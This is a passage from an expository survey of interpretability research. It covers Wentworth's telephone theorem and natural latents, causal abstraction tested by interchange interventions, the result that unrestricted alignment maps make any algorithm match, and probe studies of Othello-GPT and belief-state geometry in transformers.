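and f(Mₙ) must be sufficient for predicting M₀. Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. In the game, information about the length of the message would survive if every version had the same length as the one before. Suppose each player passes on two yes-or-no facts, one perfectly and the other with a mistake one time in ten. After ten players, the first fact still carries its full bit, but only 0.008 bits of the second remain.

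For a box of gas, the "messages" are the states of all the molecules at successive moments. Chaotic collisions soon make most of the detail useless for prediction, but the quantities that physicists already use stay the same: the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

Wentworth illustrates an important loophole with pieces of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then cuts two to match each of those, and so on. If every cut adds an independent error of about a millimetre, no piece ever exactly matches the one it was copied from. But as the number of pieces grows, more of the errors cancel, so the average length changes less from each generation to the next. After any number of generations, the average still gives the original length to within about a millimetre. Information can thus survive indefinitely through a constraint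 that never holds exactly, as long as there are enough copies.

### Fifty thousand noisy variables

Wentworth had tested the basic idea earlier in 2021 on a simulated network of about 50,000 random variables, with no training involved. He scattered points over a plane, connected neighbouring points into triangles, and made each variable a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus independent Gaussian noise. He picked out neighbourhoods that were far apart and asked how many numbers from one neighbourhood were relevant to another.

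In a linear Gaussian system, the rank of the covariance matrix between two groups of variables is the number of weighted sums of the first group needed to predict the second as well as possible. Wentworth compared a neighbourhood of 109 variables with one of 129. At most seven weighted sums could be distinguished from rounding error, and he thought the true number was probably three. When he replaced the second neighbourhood with a third, the maximum was eight, and the true number was again probably three. The two most important sums were nearly the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996.

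When Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood, the number of variables on its edge grew, but the size of the summary stayed about the same. This suggests that the summary isn't just a list of the edge variables, even though everything has to pass through them.

The results depend largely on the network's layout. In a network laid out on a plane, most pairs of points are far apart. Wentworth also tried random networks in which any two points are only a few steps apart. The summaries then had 10 or 12 dimensions and did not consistently match for different partners. The size of the weights also matters. If they are too small, noise destroys everything, and if they are too large, a single pattern dominates the system. He chose weights at the boundary between the two, expecting this to be the hardest case.

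Noise also limits how much useful information each of these few numbers can carry, so the simulation is good evidence that small summaries arise in at least one kind of system without being designed. It is weak evidence about neural networks, which are neither linear nor laid out on a plane. Wentworth suggested that the same method could reveal the variables in a machine-learning model if the model were deep and close enough to linear and Gaussian, a condition he called hypothetical. Chan and colleagues report that the attempt to use linear approximations more generally did not work.

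### Natural latents

A later version of the theory doesn't need a long chain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, which the agent infers rather than observes. Their latent variables may be completely different. The question is when Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

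The answer uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, considered across two well-separated chunks that are each small but contain many molecules. Temperature satisfies redundancy because measuring either chunk gives almost the same value. It also satisfies mediation, since once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing about the molecules in one chunk from the exact state of those in the other.

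Few interesting variables meet the conditions exactly, so we also need an approximate version. Λ mediates to within ε bits if I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, where the left side is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ. Λ is redundant to within ε bits if H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the redundancy condition again needs a stated precision, because two chunks of gas whose temperatures agree to three decimal places may well differ at the twelfth.

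The central theorem is that any variable that mediates determines any variable that is redundant. To prove the exact case, suppose that Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant. Once we fix the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But we can compute Alice's variable from either of them, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's variable also fixes Alice's. In the approximate case, someone who knows Bob's variable has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty left about Alice's, where ε₁ is the error in mediation and ε₂ the error in redundancy.

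Wentworth and Lorell work this out for another coin of unknown bias, again with a uniform prior. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, so the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first result. Most of that uncertainty comes from cases where the coin is very nearly fair. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε₁ is zero, and the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first result.

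If Alice uses a natural latent, she can therefore always translate Bob's variable into hers, provided that his mediates, because his then determines hers. The paper also proves that only a natural latent guarantees this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, or he could use X₂. If Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, we must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

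An exact natural latent exists only when X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that we can determine from either variable alone. Any such latent is unique up to relabelling, because any two of them determine each other.

### What the theorems don't establish

In 2021 Wentworth wrote that the information relevant far away fits into a summary of much lower dimension than the system, and that this claim was "basically proven". Chan and colleagues object that the theorems don't address the summary's dimension. If every player in the telephone game repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still applies, but the entire message survives. Wentworth agreed that he had been a bit overexcited. He had relied on intuitions from physics, where few quantities are conserved, and now thought that the step from "deterministic" to "low-dimensional" arguably didn't hold in general.

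Natural latents have the same limitation. If Λ is an exact natural latent, its entropy equals I(X₁;X₂), the number of bits the two observables share, so it is large when they share a lot. If X₁ and X₂ are two copies of the million-entry random table, the natural latent is the whole table. Alice and Bob could translate it perfectly, but neither could describe it in fewer than about a million bits.

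The function f in the Telephone Theorem need not be simple. One commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* called the mathematics pretty tautological, because f(Mₙ) can be the list of probabilities that Mₙ gives to each possible M₀. That list is always sufficient, but it may be extremely complicated. The commenter thought Wentworth really wanted something simpler, like a temperature or an average, but the commenter had no idea how to find such a quantity in general.

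Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard it is to extract an answer. Chan and colleagues' example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version of a message determines the message completely, so by every measure in this section it holds all of the information. But someone who has only the scrambled version can't use that information. Saying that two minds have "the same" concept presumably means that translating between them is reasonably easy, and the theorems can't express that. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and said that the problem had become his main focus.

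Wentworth and his critics disagreed more about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If we describe them by their positions, we can work out from either position which side the other particle is on, so that information is redundant. If we instead use their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy can vanish, though physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world, and that it makes no sense to use variables that mix distant places. One critic remained doubtful, because it seemed perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. *Natural Latents* doesn't settle this, because it assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on X₁ and X₂.

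The critics' argument about infinite distances was stronger. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. If only what survives at infinite distance counts as an abstraction, the gear's speed doesn't qualify, and neither does nearly anything else people have words for. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares reached a similar conclusion in 2023 after long discussions with Wentworth about a related theorem on redundant information. He found that the theorem required infinitely many variables, and that its result wasn't the limit of the results for larger and larger finite numbers of variables. Soares wanted to know how the theorem could explain a concept like "window", when there are only finitely many windows.

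Soares shared the hope behind the project. He argued that even a superintelligence couldn't predict a gas molecule's velocity far into the future much better than a physicist who knows the gas's energy, unless it could simulate the whole box exactly. But he thought Wentworth's informal claims went well beyond his mathematics. For example, one theorem showed that probability distributions take a convenient form if observations have a small summary, but Soares pointed out that the project needed to explain why a small summary exists in the first place. Wentworth conceded that this was a big gap, and later that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases.

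The 2025 paper seems to answer the objection about infinity, because it needs only two observables and its error terms are finite numbers of bits that we can calculate, as in Carol's case. The other objections still apply.

### From theorems to trained networks

In interpretability, the interpreter takes Alice's place and a trained network takes Bob's. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the two halves of a photograph of a bicycle, and the interpreter's variable could be the bicycle's colour, which is visible in either half. If the theorem applies, we can guarantee without looking inside the network that its internal state determines the colour, however strange the network's own variables may be.

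But the network has to meet Bob's conditions. Its internal state must account for everything that the two halves share, and training doesn't require this of many networks. An image classifier isn't trained to predict one half of a photograph from the other, and it can discard colour if colour doesn't help it tell bicycles from motorcycles. A language model is a better candidate because it predicts later text from earlier text, but it would also have to make at least approximately the same predictions as the interpreter.

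Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee may be of little use. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, so a network that only stores a copy of half the photograph would meet the mediation condition. Its state would determine the colour, but the interpreter would still have to recognise bicycles in a photograph. The theorem can show that a concept is recoverable from the network, but not that any neuron or direction stands for it.

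The argument from noise doesn't carry over easily to networks either. The layers of a simple network form a chain like the one in the telephone game, since each depends only on the one before, but the chain is short and in ordinary use the network adds no noise to its activations. A layer loses information about the input only if it maps different states to the same state. Noise in the world may well explain why a network can ignore the cat's hairs, but the activations may still contain information about them.

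Whether networks converge on shared variables is therefore a matter for experiment. Chan and colleagues described the evidence as mixed in 2023. Different image networks often contained similar circuits and learned to classify examples in a similar order. But researchers who trained small networks on a type of algebra problem that same year found that the networks learned different representations, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data. Wentworth and Lorell are more confident that networks converge. They cite work from 2024 suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations, and they note that engineers can merge separately trained models. However, most of these networks learn from text and photographs that people made, so they might share variables because they share training data, rather than because there is only one good set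 of summaries.

Wentworth's own early attempts to compute natural abstractions also had mixed results. He reported in 2022 that the method basically failed on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of black and white cells, but that a local version worked quite well on a network that generates images. He hadn't written up either experiment at the time.

These conditions all concern which values occur together when a system runs undisturbed, so a sufficient summary may still fail when an experimenter intervenes.

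## Causal theory: when a simpler model matches the network under intervention

Being able to read a quantity from a network's internal state doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose two networks each take three digits, a, b and c, and output their sum. In both, an interpreter can work out a + b exactly from a certain group of neurons. The first, the stepwise network, takes a + b from that group and adds c. In the second, the bypass network, the group holds copies of a and b, but later layers take only a from it and get b and c from other neurons. The outputs and the interpreter's values for a + b are correct on all 1,000 inputs in both networks, so checking them can't tell the networks apart.

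In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that part of a system represents a property only if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The group in the bypass network carries information about a + b, but the network doesn't use it as a + b.

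### Intervening and summarising in either order

Causal theory defines "use" precisely, in terms of what happens when someone changes a variable. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a chosen fixed value, and everything that depends on that variable changes accordingly.

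A network is already a causal model with one variable per activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, we therefore know all the low-level causal facts about it. The interpreter adds a much smaller high-level model, such as S = a + b followed by output = S + c.

Two maps connect the network L to the high-level model H. The map τ turns a state of the network into values of the high-level variables, and the map ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the high-level model. The high-level model matches if, for every intervention i that the interpreter allows,

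τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where "Run" means working out all the variables after the intervention. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it and then summarises the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention first and applies it to the simple model. The two routes have to end in the same place. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in 2017 under the name exact transformation.

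Beckers and Halpern gave a stricter version in 2019, called constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and its own rule for computing its value from that group. *Causal Abstraction* breaks this kind of simplification into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. For the stepwise network, an interpreter ignores all neurons outside the chosen groups, treats a group of neurons as the single variable S, and merges the 100 possible pairs (a, b) into 19 possible sums. If all pairs are equally likely, a pair has 6.64 bits of entropy and its sum has 4.03, so S drops 2.61 bits.

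### Swapping the running total

An interchange intervention, which sets part of the network's state to the value it takes on another input, can test the proposed model. On (2, 3, 4), S is 5 and the output is 9, while on (7, 1, 5), S is 8 and the output is 13. If we run the network on (2, 3, 4) again but replace the state of the S group with its state from (7, 1, 5), the high-level model predicts 8 + 4 = 12. This is a good test because 12 is the wrong total for both inputs, so the network can't produce it by ignoring the swap or by copying the other input's answer.

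The stepwise network outputs 12. The bypass network takes 7 from the group and still gets 3 and 4 from elsewhere, so it outputs 14. If the experimenter instead takes the group's state from (4, 4, 5), where S is also 8, the bypass network outputs 11. The states (7, 1) and (4, 4) have the same summary, but swapping them in gives different outputs, so S leaves out something that affects the rest of the network.

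The group can hold more than S, provided the extra detail doesn't affect the output. Consider a network that keeps a, b and c in separate neurons until its last layer, which adds all three at once. Swapping the neurons for a and b together gives 7 + 1 + 4 = 12, as the high-level model predicts, and every other swap works too. But if the interpreter swaps the neurons for b and c instead, the same network also matches a model that adds b and c first. The network does not hold either partial sum as a separate number.

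A match therefore shows that the rest of the network responds to the pair only through its sum, which is what an interpreter needs to know to ignore the other 2.61 bits. This conclusion is weaker than the usual verbal claim that the network "computes a + b first".

### Scoring the swaps

Trained networks rarely match a simple model on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the fraction of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. The adding networks have 1,000 possible starting inputs and 100 pairs to swap in, which makes 100,000 tests. The stepwise network scores 100 percent. The bypass network gives the predicted answer only when the two inputs have the same b, so it scores 10 percent, even though its accuracy on ordinary inputs is perfect.

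IIA scores should be compared with a baseline. A network in which the group had no effect would still score 6.7 percent, because that is how often two random pairs have the same sum, in which case the swap should change nothing. If the output is yes or no and both answers are equally common, guessing scores 50 percent. IIA is also an average, so it can hide a consistent failure. If the group stores every sum correctly except 9 + 9, which it stores as 17, the network fails on every swap from (9, 9) but still scores 99 percent.

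We can then describe the network as computing a + b with occasional mistakes, or as computing a + b except on (9, 9), where it computes 17. Only the second description matches the network perfectly, but under it the network can never be wrong, because whatever it does counts as correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that talk of misrepresentation depends on being able to prefer a simpler, slightly inaccurate model to an exact one. They suggest that simpler models may also predict behaviour better in general.

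Interchange interventions use only values that arise on some input. In the adding networks these are the sums from 0 to 18, so an experimenter can't tell from a perfect score what would happen if the group were set to a state that represents 30, or to one that represents no number.

### Variables that no neuron holds

In the examples so far, each variable has its own neurons. Training often spreads variables over the same neurons instead. Suppose two neurons hold

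x = 3S − 4c and y = 4S + 3c

and the last layer outputs (7y − x)/25, which equals S + c. On (2, 3, 4) the neurons hold −1 and 32, and on (7, 1, 5) they hold 4 and 47. Swapping only x gives an output of 8.8, and swapping only y gives 13.2, so no choice of neurons produces the predicted 12.

The experimenter can solve this by changing coordinates from x and y to S = (3x + 4y)/25 and c = (3y − 4x)/25. The experimenter converts the state to (S, c), replaces S with 8, and converts back, which gives x = 8 and y = 44. The output is then 12. The function that changes the coordinates is called an alignment map. It has to be reversible so that the experimenter can turn the edited values back into activations. Here it rotates the two axes and changes their scale.

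Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a trained network that needed this step. The network saw two pairs of objects and had to say yes if both pairs matched or both differed, and no otherwise. Two diamonds therefore go with two identical faces, but not with a smile and a frown. Psychologists use versions of this task to study abstract thought in children and animals. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find separate groups of neurons for those two results. They then trained a rotation on such swaps, and after the rotation the algorithm matched the network.

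### When merged states have different effects

If two states in the same group of the partition have different effects, as (7, 1) and (4, 4) do in the bypass network, then "set S to 8" has no definite meaning. The usual definitions of causal abstraction exclude such summaries. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the rule that excludes them the abstract invariance condition and note that it probably fails whenever someone compresses data without taking care to satisfy it. Total cholesterol, for example, combines HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind goes up.

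Their solution is to read an intervention on the summary as a random choice among the detailed interventions that it could stand for. In their main example, an insurance claim succeeds 90 percent of the time under one cheap plan and 10 percent of the time under another. An analyst who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive has merged the two. One company sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one. If someone gives a customer of that company "a cheap plan", the claim succeeds with probability

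0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A second company sells the two plans in the opposite proportions, so the probability for its customers is 0.26.

In the detailed model, the company affects the claim only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company still matters after the analyst fixes the type of plan, because it indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has. The coarse causal diagram therefore needs an extra arrow from company to claim. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and prove that anyone with the full detailed model can build a coarse one that gives the right probability for every causal question about the coarse variables.

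One test of the extra arrows used pictures of coloured handwritten digits, each summarised only as light or dark. A model without the extra arrow didn't learn the right probabilities however much data it had. With the arrow, the model's error kept falling as the data increased, and it was lower than that of a model trained on the full pictures.

We can apply the same idea to the bypass network. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8. If we choose one of them at random and swap it into the run on (2, 3, 4), the output is equally likely to be any number from 7 to 15. That is a true statement about the network, though much less useful than "the output is 12". (The weights in the insurance example depend on the company. A network's input fixes its state completely, so an interpreter would have to choose the weights in some other way.)

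An average effect like this also depends on the population. If the first company stopped selling the bad plan, the effect of "a cheap plan" on its customers would rise from 0.74 to 0.9, even though neither plan had changed. Similarly, when an experimenter switches a summary variable "on" and reports the average change in a network's output, that number may depend as much on which inputs supplied the "on" states as on the network itself.

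### With unrestricted maps, almost anything matches

Rotations are one kind of alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the definition nearly empty. If an interpreter may use any reversible map at each layer, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

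- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output follows from some state.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for modern networks. They prove that the assumption about different inputs almost surely holds for untrained transformers if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

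The adding networks show why the result holds. Suppose a network never separates a + b from the rest. Since every input has its own state, a reversible map can relabel each state with two numbers, S and a code for the complete input. (A single unrounded number can hold this code.) When the experimenter swaps in S = 8 on the input (2, 3, 4), the new label combines 8 with the code for (2, 3, 4). No ordinary input has that label, because 2 + 3 isn't 8. The map can therefore send it to any unused state, including one from which the network outputs 12. By choosing such a state for every possible swap, the interpreter gets a perfect score using a map that already contains all the answers.

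The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues returned to the task of comparing two pairs. They trained a small three-layer network to more than 99 percent accuracy and tested several algorithms on it. With rotations, the score for the algorithm that compares each pair first was substantially lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in previous work. With a flexible non-linear map, a reversible neural network, the score was close to perfect in every layer. An interpreter who used only rotations might have concluded that the comparisons are easiest to find in the early layers, but that conclusion would not hold with the non-linear map.

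The flexible map also reached an IIA of over 80 percent on untrained networks with random weights. The effect was even stronger in language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing sentences like the one in which Tom hands the keys to Anna. The proposed algorithm had a single yes-or-no variable, whether the giver is the person named first. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task, but with random weights, models of every size matched the algorithm with an IIA of 100 percent.

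These random networks don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The scores are a separate and in some ways more worrying result, because they suggest that the map itself learned to do the task.

Flexible maps sometimes failed. One algorithm for the pairs task copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in one step. Its score stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the information but the map was too small to use it. In the language task, a map trained on sentences with one set of names scored poorly on sentences with other names. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in their proof is an extreme form of overfitting, since it fits the cases it was built for without capturing a general rule.

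Researchers had met this problem before with probes, small classifiers that they train to read a property from a network's state. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself, so a high score is weak evidence about the network. Interventions have the same problem when the alignment map is powerful, although they seemed to avoid it by testing whether the network uses the information. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate about how complex a probe should be was never resolved.

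### Which maps should count

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) similarly argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, then practically any object runs practically any program. Others replied that the mapping must also preserve causes and effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of the old argument, because its maps do preserve causes and effects.

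They accept the result and keep the definition. In their view, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of maps, and even a strange map lets an experimenter exert real control over the network and correctly answer every "what if" question about the algorithm. But the map may lack explanatory value. We nearly always want to know how a system will behave on untried inputs or after more training, and a map made to fit a fixed list of swaps doesn't help us predict either.

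Suppose a child does well on the pairs task with shapes and faces. If we say that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we can predict that the child will also succeed with up and down arrows, as long as the child can tell them apart. A good map should support similar predictions about the network. When the network first receives arrows, the part of its state that stood for "same face" should stand for "same direction". Geiger, Harding and Icard expect this to happen only if the map follows the way the network encodes information, and they offer this as a possible reason to prefer linear maps.

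They add that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly difficult to learn in practice. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but training found good maps for the other algorithms and for the untrained language models. The failure on new names is better evidence for their position.

If the maps must be linear, the theorem no longer applies, but the problem isn't fully solved. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with comparisons that also works with addition. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, D = a + b and T = a + b + c, and the network outputs T and never uses D. An interpreter can relabel the pair (D, T) as (D, T − D), which is a reversible linear map, and call the new variables S and c. On input (2, 3, 4), the layer holds (5, 9), which becomes (5, 4). Swapping in S = 8 gives (8, 4), which converts back to (8, 12), and the network outputs 12. Every other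 swap also works, so the network matches the algorithm that adds a and b first, even though it never uses its stored value of a + b. The swaps work because converting back also changes T. No rotation of these two neurons would do this, so whether the network counts as matching the algorithm can depend on whether all linear maps are allowed or only rotations.

Linear maps may also miss variables that a network does use. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat a list of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction, and a linear map can't separate variables stored that way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model, though some features of such models need more than one dimension. Sutter and colleagues found that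 the scores of linear maps followed a language model's ability during training more closely than those of flexible maps. They took this as a hint in favour of linear encoding, but said they couldn't justify the intuition formally. In some cases even the linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

The theory therefore gives a precise criterion only after the interpreter has stated which maps and interventions are allowed. The claim "this network adds a and b first" can be false if maps may only use groups of neurons, true if they may use rotations, and trivial if any map is allowed. Other researchers can check a claim that names the class of maps, the set of interventions and the score. It also seems sensible to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is just as high there, most of it probably comes from the map.

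### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Even with a fixed class of maps, several algorithms can match one network, as a + b and b + c did above. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one network can match many algorithms and one algorithm can match many parts of a network. They therefore ask only whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it may be.

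They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every network, so they use an approximate test. The experimenter takes two networks and makes variants of each by altering components that don't affect the network's behaviour on the task, assuming that these variants keep the same interpretation. The experimenter then checks whether each variant's internal states are more similar to those of its source network or to those of the other network. The score, called congruity, is 0 if variants are always closer to their source and 1 if they are equally likely to be closer to either network.

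Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates, with 100 networks per algorithm, each at least 96 percent accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity also reflected the broader similarity among the four ways of sorting.

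Sun and Toneva then compared language models on naming the recipient of a gift. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one mechanism for this task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, interpreters could save a lot of work by studying a small model and applying the findings to a larger one with the same mechanism. However, some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

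To make the variants, the researchers had to know which components don't matter for the task. For the language models, they took this from the earlier studies. They measured similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's states into the other's, so two networks that run the same algorithm but encode its variables in different non-linear ways might look unrelated.

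## Experiments in which the right summary is known in advance

Researchers studying a language model usually have to guess a high-level model of it before they can test that model. For some tasks, they can instead work out from the rules which summary of the past is sufficient for predicting what comes next. They can then train a network on the task and check whether its internal state contains that summary, and what else it contains.

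### The board behind a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The position and whose turn it is are enough to work out every legal move. The position doesn't record the order of earlier moves. For example, if white starts on D5 and E4 and black on D4 and E5, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same position.

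In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. The model received only lists of moves, written in 60 arbitrary symbols, with no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent of the time after. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

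They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of tiles wrong, not much better than the 27 percent or so on an untrained network. A small non-linear probe got only 1.7 percent wrong in the best layer, but about 25 percent on an untrained network. Since the same probe did so much worse on the untrained network, the trained network must have done most of the computation needed to work out the state of each tile.

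Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network linearly represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty classified 99.6 percent of tiles correctly in the best layer, compared with 75 percent for black, white and empty.

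The first linear probes probably failed because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and which colour moves next. A linear probe can't combine these two facts, just as a weighted sum of two bits can't show whether they differ. Labelling discs "mine" or "yours" also gives a better summary, because it is enough to determine the legal next moves without a separate record of whose turn it is. The researchers knew which information the network needed, but they still had to discover how the network divided it into variables.

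Both teams also tested whether the network uses the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal ones missed), compared with 2.68 without the edit. Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can produce, which interchange interventions therefore couldn't test directly. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations.

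### One procedure or several

A person would work out the position by replaying the game and turning over discs after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this one move at a time, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues identified some of the parts it uses instead. Some of its attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier in the sequence, collect the tiles that either player has used. After these heads run in the first layer, a probe can tell empty tiles from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy. Other heads draw only on one player's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear board probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the network, which suggests that much of the position doesn't require a long chain of steps.

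The activations also show which discs the latest move turned over. This can't be worked out from the position, and the position alone is enough to list the legal moves, so the network keeps more than the sufficient summary. The extra detail affects the network's predictions. When Nanda and colleagues removed the "flipped" direction for one tile, the predictions largely changed to match a board where that disc had not been turned over, and the average number of errors relative to that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

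From about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This suggests that the network doesn't always work out the board before applying the rules. The order was often the same when they required only 90 percent of the board to be correct, or only the tiles that make the legal moves legal. Late in the game, most empty tiles are likely to be legal moves, so the network may be able to use simple local rules, such as whether an empty tile is surrounded by one player's discs.

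Editing the board still changed the predictions in these late positions, leaving an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The researchers therefore suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, though it might instead make a rough guess with local rules in early layers and correct it with the board in later ones. Either way, "it computes the board and reads off the legal moves" is an incomplete account of the late game, even though the network does use the board.

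### Keeping track of a hidden state

In Othello the moves determine the position exactly, but in most prediction problems the past leaves some doubt about the present. A hidden Markov model is a simple source of such problems. It is a process that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities that the process is in each hidden state, given the symbols so far. If b(i) is the probability of state i and the next symbol is x, the new probability of state j is

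b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process emits x and moves to j when it is in i. The denominator P(x) is the total of the numerators over all j, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that cycles through three stages, emitting 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown time gives each stage a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The probability that the process was in the "one" stage and emitted 1 is 1/3, and the probability that it was in the random stage and emitted 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The "one" stage is twice as likely to be the source, so the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random stage being next and 1/3 to the "zero" stage. The table applies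 the same rule to other short sequences.

| Symbols seen | "Zero" stage is next | "One" stage is next | Random stage is next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Once 0 and then 1 have appeared, the observer knows the stage for certain and can forget all the random bits. Three rows of the table give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after, so a summary could merge them if it only had to predict the next symbol, but not if it had to predict the whole future.

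Shai and colleagues asked which summary a network learns when it is trained only to predict the next symbol. They argue that it should learn a summary that keeps more than the next prediction requires, because a distinction that doesn't affect that prediction may affect a later one. For networks that carry a single state forward through time, this follows from a theorem. For transformers it is only a hypothesis, because they can look back at earlier positions.

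The researchers first trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. When the process's possible belief states are plotted as points in a triangle, they form a fractal. Linear regression found a plane within the network's 64-dimensional internal state where the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, it collapsed to a single spot, so the regression alone hadn't produced the shape.

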